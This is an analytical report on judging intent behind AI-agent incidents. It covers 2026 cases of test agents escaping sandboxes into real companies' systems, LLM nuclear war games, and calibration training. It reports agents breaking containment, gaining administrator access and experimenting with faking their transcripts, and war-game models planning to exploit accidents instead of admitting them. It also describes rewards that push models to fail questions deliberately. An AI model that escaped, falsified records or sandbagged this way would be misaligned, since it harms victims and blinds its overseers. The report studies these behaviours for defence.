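Claude had an easier route out than OpenAI's agents, which had to break through a barrier. Each Claude model also worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt by any of them to hide its actions. An open connection is sometimes intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online.

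Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Goal, intention and negligence

Whether an intrusion was deliberate has more than one answer when an agent breaks in by itself, because the agent's goal can differ from its developer's. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' goal was to learn how a test was scored, while OpenAI intended to measure their hacking ability inside a sealed environment. Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on how well it had sealed that environment and how it responded to warnings.

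A defender can contain an intrusion without knowing the agents' goal or who operates them. Hugging Face had to shut the agents out whether their goal was test scores or ransom money. Knowing the goal would have helped staff predict which files the agents would look for next, but knowing the operator would have helped more, because an operator who never wanted the intrusion can stop the agents directly. After Hugging Face cut the agents off, other agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems for days, until OpenAI shut down the test.

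Whether to retaliate depends mainly on whether the operator intended the attack. A counter-attack is supposed to deter people who choose to attack, and OpenAI had not chosen to. A counter-attack might also have hit a bystander, since the agents worked from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed. Schneier argues that the same break-in by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The American government would then need to find out quickly whether anyone in China had wanted the break-in, and it could use the proposed alert channel between the two countries to do so.

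Liability can arise without any intention to break in. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It does not allege that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

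OpenAI can answer that its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, but anyone testing whether models can find and exploit flaws has good reason to expect them to find one in the barrier around them. OpenAI had also discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over the package service, and it let testing resume two days later, after repairing the flaws it knew of. The dispute is likely to be over whether those repairs were enough. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), in a letter from several states, had already accused the company of failing to confirm that its isolated environment was isolated.

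The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of improper gains, and up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, though a court could count differently. Orders that change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the fines. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

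Criminal law usually gives intention more weight. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main American hacking law, and compares the break-in to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, even if he did not foresee the damage, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

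### Recognising an escaped test

The files an intruder takes can help distinguish an escaped test from a hostile operation. Suppose one in 100 intrusions by AI agents is an escaped test, and that half of escaped tests, but only one in 200 hostile operations, would take only customer files about an AI test. Finding that pattern multiplies the odds of an escaped test by 100, raising its probability from 1% to about 50%. But a hostile operator could take the same files to have an excuse. If one in 20 hostile operations did this, the probability would rise to only about 9%.

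A developer could provide better evidence by marking its agents, for example with a signed label on their network traffic that outsiders could check but not forge. Such a label would probably have been lost at Hugging Face, because the agents sent their commands through other people's machines and public websites. Marks inside the test environment, such as unique file names or dummy credentials, would be more likely to appear in a victim's records. The name of OpenAI's package service accidentally served as such a mark.

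The developer would have to keep the signing key and its own records out of the agents' reach. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access and experimented with faking their transcripts, so they might have copied or removed a label they could reach. A defender can infer very little from a missing label, because hostile operators will not label their agents. Defenders can use a genuine label to identify the developer, but not to determine what the developer wanted.

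The defender also needs a contact at the AI developer who can search its records for specific traces, such as an account or a machine name, before answering. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in contact on 17 July, three days before they connected the agents to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had asked that day whether the agents belonged to OpenAI, OpenAI might well have said no in good faith. Even after a search, a negative answer is only as reliable as the search itself. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs and still missed the fourth incident.

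Disclosing incidents promptly helped. Hugging Face's announcement led OpenAI to contact it the next day, and OpenAI's own announcement led Anthropic to start its review two days later. Anthropic found its first three incidents within another day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest of these dated from April. A fourth, which emerged in August, dated from January. Hugging Face's first announcement did not include the network name that later helped to identify OpenAI. Sharing that name privately with the main AI developers might have identified the source sooner without telling a real attacker what investigators knew.

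A hostile operator could still claim that its agents had escaped from a test. OpenAI's claim is credible because outsiders examined the agents' transcripts, and because Hugging Face had collected its own evidence before OpenAI knew of any connection. Inventing more than a thousand long transcripts to match those records would be very difficult. But an operator could deliberately build a badly sealed test, give the agents a reason to go after a chosen victim, and let them escape. The transcripts would then be genuine, and investigators would have to look for evidence of intent in the decisions of the people who designed the test, which METR's inquiry into the agents' behaviour was not set up to examine.

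Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, and it had little to gain from attacking Hugging Face. With a less trusted operator, investigators would need to ask who had chosen the test's outside connections, what warnings staff had ignored and whether the supposed accidents kept harming the same victim. Liability for negligence would also make claiming an accident less attractive, because even an operator who was believed would have to pay for the damage.

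## How language models judge hostile intent

Investigators of the 2026 break-ins had to work out what AI agents were trying to do. In other settings, language models judge intent. Intelligence analysts ask chatbots to interpret evidence, and security centres use agents to sort alerts. A model that mistakes harmless events for hostile ones could therefore cause confrontations.

Three kinds of mistake can lead to a needless confrontation. A model can get a fact wrong, for example by reporting a login from abroad that never happened. It can have the facts right but misjudge the intent, as the analysts in Illinois did when they mistook a contractor's login from Russia for a break-in. Or it can judge both correctly and still choose too aggressive a response, such as shutting down a plant over a 1% chance of attack. Checking the original records will catch the first mistake but not the other two.

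### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. Two of the four said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

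An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included the nuclear parts. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Officials called off the boarding after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

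That mistake was a false factual claim about the ship's cargo. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the chatbot may have invented the parts or mistaken ordinary industrial goods for them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone asked it whether China meant harm or what the military should do. Officers chose the response, and it might have been defensible if the cargo had been what they believed.

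The standard report format hid how weak the evidence was. If 90% of finished reports about ships' cargoes are correct but only 50% of unchecked chatbot answers are, a commander who receives a chatbot's answer formatted as a finished report will trust it far too much. The messages NORAD used to test its communication lines caused a similar problem in 1980 because they had the same format as a real attack warning.

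The story depends on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, Schuler reports, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding. If comparable errors had happened before, as CNN's sources also said according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the problem goes beyond one careless analyst.

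### A vending machine fee reported as a crime

People made the later decisions about the Chinese ship, but an agent working alone can make all three mistakes in a row. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Each task was simple, such as ordering stock or setting prices, but the agents often performed worse as the simulation went on.

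In one run, an agent wrongly believed it had closed the business. When the simulation kept charging the usual daily fee, the agent concluded that someone was stealing from its account and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI.

The agent's false belief that the business had closed only partly explains its accusation. Even if the business had closed, a continuing charge would much more likely have been a billing mistake than a theft, so the agent also misjudged the intent behind the charge. It then contacted the police when it could first have asked about the bill. This is one episode in a simulation with a model from 2024, so it shows how one error can lead to another but not how often this happens.

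### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have studied aggressive choices by language models mostly through war games. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. These experiments mainly recorded what the models did, so they reveal little about whether the models had misread their opponents.

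The nuclear crisis game Payne built for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides some evidence on how language models judge hostile intent. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced its intended action and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could later compare the other's announcement with its action.

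The models were very aggressive, and none chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. That figure appears to count every action at or above the level of a limited strike, and two of those actions are only threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower.

The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The lowest nuclear-level action was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The game notified the model of the accident but showed its opponent only the more severe action.

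Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The game prompted models to consider telling their opponents about these accidents, but no model said that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this could be useful.

In two games, an accident turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war. In one of them, it had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. The paper's main text explains that GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war in these games, although some of its footnotes say that it did.

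### Could the opponents have recognised an accident?

Payne concludes that opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression, and compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. Payne supports the conclusion with two quotations but doesn't count how often opponents misinterpreted accidents.

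The opponents' suspicion was partly justified. Based on Payne's percentages for each model, actions went well beyond the announced intention about 105 times in the tournament. Even if these included all 46 accidents, the other 56% were deliberate. A model that always called such actions deliberate would therefore have been right more often than wrong, but it should not have been certain, because up to 44% could have been accidents.

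In one of the two quotations, Gemini remarked after an accident that Claude had exceeded its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Accidents alone would almost never produce that record, since even at the maximum risk of 15% a turn, four or more accidents in five turns would happen only about twice in 1,000 tries. Gemini was probably wrong about the latest escalation but right about the overall pattern.

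An opponent who knew that an accident raised an action by at most three steps could have inferred that any bigger jump was at least partly deliberate. In one game, Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy cities, which was six steps higher. A smaller jump followed by a return to the earlier level would have been better evidence of an accident.

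An admission would have helped only if the opponent believed it, and a model that had attacked deliberately could also claim it was an accident. Neither side in the game could prove such a claim, whereas OpenAI could let outsiders examine its agents' transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in.

The game also encouraged models to read accidents as hostile. It showed each player a list of the opponent's largest nuclear escalations beyond its stated intentions, and this list could include accidents. In the example Payne reproduces, the list is headed "Betrayal Memory (significant past deceptions)", so a model that treated an accident as a deception may simply have followed this heading.

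The models' forecasts are better evidence of general bias, because Payne could compare them with what opponents did. On the game's numerical scale, which runs from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 55 points, Claude overestimated it by only 6, and GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43. If all language models strongly tended to expect hostility, all three should have overestimated it.

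These averages are only a rough measure. Neighbouring actions are often about 10 points apart among conventional options but 100 or more apart at the higher nuclear levels, so a few nuclear forecasts can dominate the result. A model could also correctly forecast what an opponent will do next while misunderstanding why.

### Prompts that reward escalation

The scenarios gave the models strong reasons to escalate. In one, the player holding more territory after 15 turns won everything. In another, each side was warned that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack, and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory under the scoring rules. A model could therefore choose a nuclear strike because it was a good move, without judging its opponent to be especially hostile.

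GPT-5.2 apparently did this in the territorial contest. It was losing on the final turn and justified a limited nuclear strike by saying the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It won that game. Across the tournament, it lost all four games without a deadline against other models, but won six of the eight with one.

Payne answers the charge of priming by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently under the same prompts, and that each kept its own style whichever country it played. The prompts therefore did not fully determine the results. But they could still have made all three models more aggressive, and the tournament had no version with neutral wording to test this.

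When warned of an imminent attack, Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on flawed information could start the war it was trying to prevent. It first returned its forces to their pre-crisis positions. In a different match, Gemini launched all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, arguing that its opponent's repeated final warnings were cover for a strike. Claude treated the warning as a claim that might be wrong, as the commanders in the Chinese ship case needed to do with their report.

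The models may also have recognised that they were playing a game, because the countries were called State Alpha and State Beta and the players received regular updates on territory and fighting power. Launching nuclear weapons in a board game doesn't show how a person would behave as president, and the same may be true of a model. Recognising a test could also make a model more cautious, if it expects someone to judge its answers.

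But a model that believes it is in a game can still take actions with real consequences. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it broke into a real company's systems. The war games are therefore a good reason to test models carefully before they advise on military crises, but the escalation rates in those games are a poor estimate of how often models would escalate in a real crisis.

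### Judging a whistleblower's motives

Outside war games, models can be less suspicious than people. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. In different versions, the physician keeps quiet, reports the fraud inside the clinic, tells the authorities or goes to the press. Models rated how much he was motivated by duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm his colleague, and Wu and Shi compared these ratings with people's ratings from earlier studies.

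Google's Gemma 4 12B rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did on a six-point scale. Four recent Claude models and five older models from several companies also attributed less malice than people did to a doctor who reported fraud.

These models might have represented malice internally without reporting it, since their training discourages unkind remarks. Wu and Shi tested this on Gemma with linear probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents a particular idea. They trained the probes on short stories that stated a character's motive, and put the probe readings and the model's ratings on the same scale, where 1 corresponds to stories that state the motive and 0 to stories that state its opposite.

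When Dr Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic, the probe for a wish to harm read 0.10 and Gemma's own rating was −0.02, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the story stated outright that he wanted to harm his colleague, the probe read between 0.90 and 1.01. So the probe could detect malice when it was present, and Gemma's low rating did not seem to mask a suspicion. Its ratings did overstate good motives. For duty, the probe read 0.69 but the rating was 1.18.

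The probes were less reliable for self-interest. A sentence about the two doctors competing for a job raised Gemma's rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the probe reading by only 0.03. A probe can therefore miss something that affects the model's answer, so anyone using one to check a security agent's suspicions would first have to test it on that task.

For a similar story about an insurance employee, Wu and Shi had Gemma generate open-ended explanations of the motive. A wish to harm or embarrass colleagues appeared in 8.5–16.3% of people's answers and at most 1% of Gemma's. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to 55–93%. A sentence of similar length about moving an armchair had little effect.

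A grudge is evidence of a wish to harm, so the answers should change, but a security agent would need to judge by how much. Raising its estimate of sabotage from 1% to 55% because of one sentence about a grudge would be right only if saboteurs were about 120 times as likely as innocent people to have such a grudge. At Maroochy, the council had turned down the saboteur for a job, which was a useful clue, but many people are turned down for jobs and never damage anything.

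Dr Bauer is fictional and has no true motive, so the human ratings offer a comparison but cannot show that the models were wrong. The results do show that language models do not always assume hostility. The war games presented the models with a dangerous rival, while the story was about a doctor who had discovered fraud. A security agent may be instructed to look for intruders, which could make it more suspicious than the same model reading about a doctor.

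### Deciding whom to trust

Intent also matters when a model judges whether what it reads is true. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (NeurIPS 2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested whether models take account of a speaker's incentives. For example, a salesperson who earns a commission has a reason to praise a product, so the praise is weaker evidence that the product is good.

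In controlled experiments, language models discounted claims from biased sources much as people do, and their answers were consistent with mathematical models of how a rational listener should learn from such claims. Their answers matched the mathematical models much less closely for sponsored online adverts, which contain more distracting information. Drawing the language models' attention to the intentions and incentives behind the adverts substantially improved the match.

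A security agent faces this problem when it reads an email or a log entry that an attacker could have written. In OpenSec, instructions planted in such material sometimes influenced the agents' actions. The advert results suggest that reminding an agent to consider who wrote a message and why might help. But advertisers seldom hide that they are selling something, while an attacker will try to look like a colleague or ordinary software.

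### What nobody has measured in these studies

None of these experiments tested whether models could tell accidents from attacks when the evidence was ambiguous and the researchers knew the cause. Payne's game came closest because it recorded the cause of every escalation, but opponents were not asked how likely an accident was. The tests of alert-sorting agents had known answers, but almost none of the harmless alerts were caused by faults.

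The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, which has accidental, intentional and ambiguous scenes, could be adapted to test how language models judge intent. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) instead uses models to score people's answers, so its results concern how well models do that scoring. A model could score hostility in those answers accurately and still be too suspicious when it judges the scenes itself.

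These studies therefore do not show how often defensive agents in real use mistake accidents or faults for attacks. Even a model's score on a questionnaire would not show this, because a deployed agent's error rate also depends on its instructions, its search tools and the mix of faults and attacks it encounters. Organisations that use such agents could make a first estimate by comparing the agent's verdict on each recorded incident with the cause that staff eventually found.

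## Training and testing a system to state its uncertainty about intent

Seismologists have worked for decades on a similar problem: telling underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, which shake the ground in much the same way. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids such tests, and the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors. Its data centre screens out events that are clearly natural, or man-made but not nuclear, and leaves governments to judge the rest.

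### Earthquake or nuclear test?

The main test compares two measurements of the same event. The body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from fast waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from slower waves that travel along the ground. For a given mb, an explosion usually has a smaller Ms than an earthquake. Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, give the rule. The centre screens out an event if

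mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64

where σ is the uncertainty of the difference. Adding 1.96σ means that a poorly measured event has to look even more like an earthquake before the centre dismisses it.

The table applies the rule to their three mining events and to two events described in Bowers and Selby's *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009).

| Event | mb | Ms | Difference | Result under this rule |
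|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining event, north-west Russia, 2022 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | Screened out |
| Mining event, Tennessee, 2021 | 4.0 | None | Unknown | Insufficient data |
| Mining event, Kiruna, Sweden, 2020 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 | Not screened out |
| Earthquake near China's Lop Nor test site, 2003 | 4.3 | 3.63 | 0.67 | Not screened out |
| North Korean nuclear test, 2006 | 3.94 | 2.83 | 1.11 | Not screened out |

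Alvizuri and colleagues' slides also give an Ms of 3.9 for Kiruna, but that would still leave the difference above 0.64. The Lop Nor earthquake looked like an explosion in other ways. Seismologists identified it as an earthquake by modelling its surface waves at 16 stations, most outside the treaty's network.

The centre had based an earlier version of the rule on larger explosions, and that version put the small North Korean test slightly on the earthquake side of the line on a chart of the two magnitudes. Bowers and Selby add that nobody fully understands why the comparison works for explosions, so it is hard to know how far to trust it for new kinds of test.

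The depth criterion relies on a simpler fact, that nobody can bury a bomb 10 kilometres down. The centre screens out an event if it is at least 97.5% confident that the source was deeper than 10 kilometres. But depth is hard to measure from far away, because a deeper source that started slightly later produces almost the same arrival times as a shallower one. The centre therefore added an allowance of about 20 kilometres for errors in its model of the Earth. With that allowance, the criterion screened out only about 15% of events.

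Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, report how the centre classifies the 34,000 to 39,000 events it reviews in a typical year. It screens out about 32%. Another 35% have an mb below 3.5, too small for screening, and 19% have insufficient data for the centre to calculate a score on any criterion. The remaining 14%, about 5,000 events a year, are "not screened out", which means only that no criterion has ruled out an explosion.

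The centre also calculates a score from the ratio of two kinds of body wave but does not use it, because doing so might screen out a real explosion. This leaves governments with more harmless events to examine, which is a sensible trade-off for missing fewer tests.

### The Kara Sea earthquake

On 16 August 1997 a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. CIA analysts first told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Later that month the American government said publicly that the tremor had "explosive characteristics". Russia replied that it was an ordinary earthquake and demanded an apology.

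The analysts had some reason for suspicion, because Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments on the island that month. The nearest station in the treaty's network was also out of service that day. Even so, a prototype of the data centre used other stations to locate the tremor automatically within about an hour. In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, Richards and Kim (1997) place the source beneath the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometres from the test site, where the water is some 400 metres deep. A secret test there would have needed a large drilling operation, and nobody had reported one.

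Other evidence also pointed to an earthquake. A station in Finland had recorded both this tremor and a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. The tremor's mix of wave types was typical of an earthquake, and its two main waves arrived about eight seconds further apart than those from the test, so it could not have come from the test site. A smaller tremor followed nearby four hours later, as often happens after an earthquake.

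The government still took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). A panel of experts convened by the CIA's director concluded that the tremor was almost certainly unconnected with the experiments and was not nuclear. The panel would not say whether the cause was an earthquake or a conventional explosion, although the seismologist Lynn Sykes said specialists in four countries strongly agreed it was an earthquake. The aftershock and the waveforms support that view. But what mattered for the treaty was whether the event was nuclear, and the panel could answer that without determining the exact cause.

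The CTBTO gave a good model for abstention in a 2026 dispute, when it explained why it was uncertain and what could resolve the doubt. American officials had accused China of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 with a magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied it. The CTBTO (2026) said that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tonnes of explosive power at which it can identify a test. It said it could not confidently assess the cause from these data alone. It added that the test-ban treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions, but only once it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it.

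### Why cyber incidents are harder

Seismologists can learn from tens of thousands of earthquakes a year, none of which are disguised to mislead them. A government might try to disguise a nuclear test, but doing so would be very expensive. Richards and Kim estimate that muffling an explosion of a few thousand tonnes enough to look like a magnitude 3 event would take an underground cavity of more than 100,000 cubic metres. An intruder in a computer system may be able to hide evidence much more easily, by altering a log with one command.

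Seismic evidence is also harder to tamper with than the records of a cyber incident. More than 10,000 seismographs around the world operate for purposes other than monitoring nuclear tests, and a government cannot tamper with most of them. After a cyber incident, nearly all the records may be on computers that the intruder has entered.

Identifying a nuclear explosion practically settles whether it was deliberate, but this is not true of explosions in general. When the Russian submarine Kursk sank in August 2000, seismologists found that the larger of two disturbances was an underwater explosion equal to about five tonnes of TNT, but they could not tell from the seismic waves that it was an accident. Most cyber incidents are similar, because investigators may know exactly which command stopped a pump without knowing whether anyone meant to stop it.

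### Scoring a stated probability

To train a system to give honest probabilities, developers need to score them. One way is the Brier score, a penalty equal to (q − a)², where q is the stated probability of an attack and a is 1 if the event was an attack and 0 if it was not.

Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of attack. The average penalty then depends on what the system states:

| Stated probability | Average penalty |
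|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

The system gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability. If the true probability is p and the system states q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Penalising the distance between q and a would not be proper, because stating 0% would then earn the lowest average penalty whenever the true probability was below 50%.

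The Brier score is a weak guide when attacks are rare. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a system that assigns every event a 1% chance of being one overstates the danger a hundredfold, but its average penalty is only about 0.0001 higher than if it had assigned the correct 0.01%. The error matters because it moves the estimate from far below the 0.5% threshold for disconnecting an office laptop to above it.

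The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is more sensitive to small probabilities than the Brier score. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. When an attack occurs, a system that gave it a probability of 1% receives a penalty of 4.6, and one that gave it 0.01% receives 9.2. The Brier penalties would be 0.98 and almost 1. If the system gave the attack a probability of 0, the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so developers usually limit how close to 0 or 1 the stated probabilities can go.

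### Training a language model to state its confidence

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The usual reward for answering questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which doesn't penalize confident guesses. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a language model give both an answer and its confidence in that answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward. At 90% confidence, a correct answer then earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

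If the model's stated confidence equals the probability p that its answer is correct, its average reward is p². The average reward is therefore highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be correct and gives that answer's true probability.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups.

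| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error on similar questions | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. Merely asking the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is large. A model would have that error if it gave answers with 80% confidence and was right 59% of the time. A security system trained on one company's incidents might be similarly overconfident at another company.

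The balance between the two parts of the reward also matters. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets.

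Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the reward for correctness gives the model a reason to fail hard questions deliberately. The average reward for an honest answer becomes 2p² − p, where p is the chance of being correct, and this is negative when p is below 50%. In Tan and colleagues' experiment on questions with missing evidence, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. The same reward barely changed accuracy on one mathematics dataset and reduced it almost to zero on another.

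A system that judges intent could avoid this problem by giving only a probability of attack, with no separate verdict, because it would then have no wrong answer to choose. Developers should also keep the stated probability independent of how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Tan and colleagues show that some rewards make models lean towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence. A system trained to exaggerate the chance of attack, because missed attacks are so harmful, would mislead anyone who used it for a decision where mistakes had different consequences.

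An operator who needs to know what to repair may still need more than a single probability of attack. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to list three possible answers with a probability for each. On a medical dataset, adding a reward for calibration cut the calibration error for the whole list from 0.13 to 0.02. But the first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give a single answer.

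On the questions with missing evidence, the models tended to give three probabilities that added up to 100%, although the correct answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. A security system that did the same might divide 100% between a faulty update, a mistyped setting and a stolen password when the real cause was something else. Its list should include "another cause", and its training should include cases where that is the right answer.

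These studies show that the right reward can improve a model's calibration on questions with known answers. None of them trained a model to tell faults from attacks, so using such a reward for judgments of intent is still a proposal.

### When to answer "cannot tell"

Tan and colleagues describe a scoring rule by Adam Kalai and colleagues that allows a system to abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence required for an answer. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns −1 on average, so the system should abstain. At 95% it earns 0.5, so the system should answer.

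Scoring only accuracy gives no points for either an abstention or a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. OpenSec, the simulation of security incidents, went further and penalised "unknown".

Giving 0 points for abstaining is appropriate only if waiting does no harm. If an intruder may be copying files in the meantime, the penalty for abstaining should reflect the likely loss. The system can also decline to name a cause while still recommending a reversible response. For example, it might report a 30% chance of attack and advise disconnecting one laptop and telephoning its owner.

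Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough evidence should confidently answer "not enough information" or give its best guess with very low confidence. For intent, as for attribution, the system should report the probability, how good its evidence is, and what evidence is missing.

### Conformal prediction and adapting attackers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a system's probabilities into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. A set that contains both "fault" and "attack" is equivalent to an answer of "cannot tell".

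Suppose an organisation has 99 past incidents with known causes, and wants the system's set of possible causes to include the true one at least 90% of the time. For each incident, it records one minus the probability the system gave the true cause. It sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that number is 0.8, the set for a new incident includes every cause the system gives at least a 20% chance. An incident rated 70% fault and 30% attack therefore gets the answer "fault or attack", while one rated 95% fault and 5% attack gets "fault".

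The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the sets may then be too large to be useful. But it requires the old and new incidents to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool.

An attacker who adapts to the system violates this assumption. Someone who learns how the system works can shape an attack until the system rates it 95% likely to be a fault, and the set will then wrongly exclude attack as a possible cause. If every new attack does this, the set will miss all of them, whatever its record on the 99 old incidents. Updating the list of incidents helps only after someone has discovered the new attacks.

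Even if attackers don't adapt, the guarantee applies only on average over all incidents, so when attacks are rare the system can meet it while missing every attack. The organisation could calculate a separate cut-off from past attacks, but it would need at least nine of them for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee, and few water companies have even nine to draw on.

### Scenarios that differ only in their cause

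A good test of judgement about intent would use matched scenarios with the same symptoms, where only the cause differs. The studies above include no standard test of this kind for faults and attacks, so this design is a proposal.

At 2 a.m. a pump at a waterworks stops because its controller has received a speed setting of zero. The log shows a technician's name. The technician may have mistyped the setting during planned maintenance, an intruder may have used the technician's password, or a software update may have reset the controller under the last user's name. The alarms and pump readings would be identical in all three cases.

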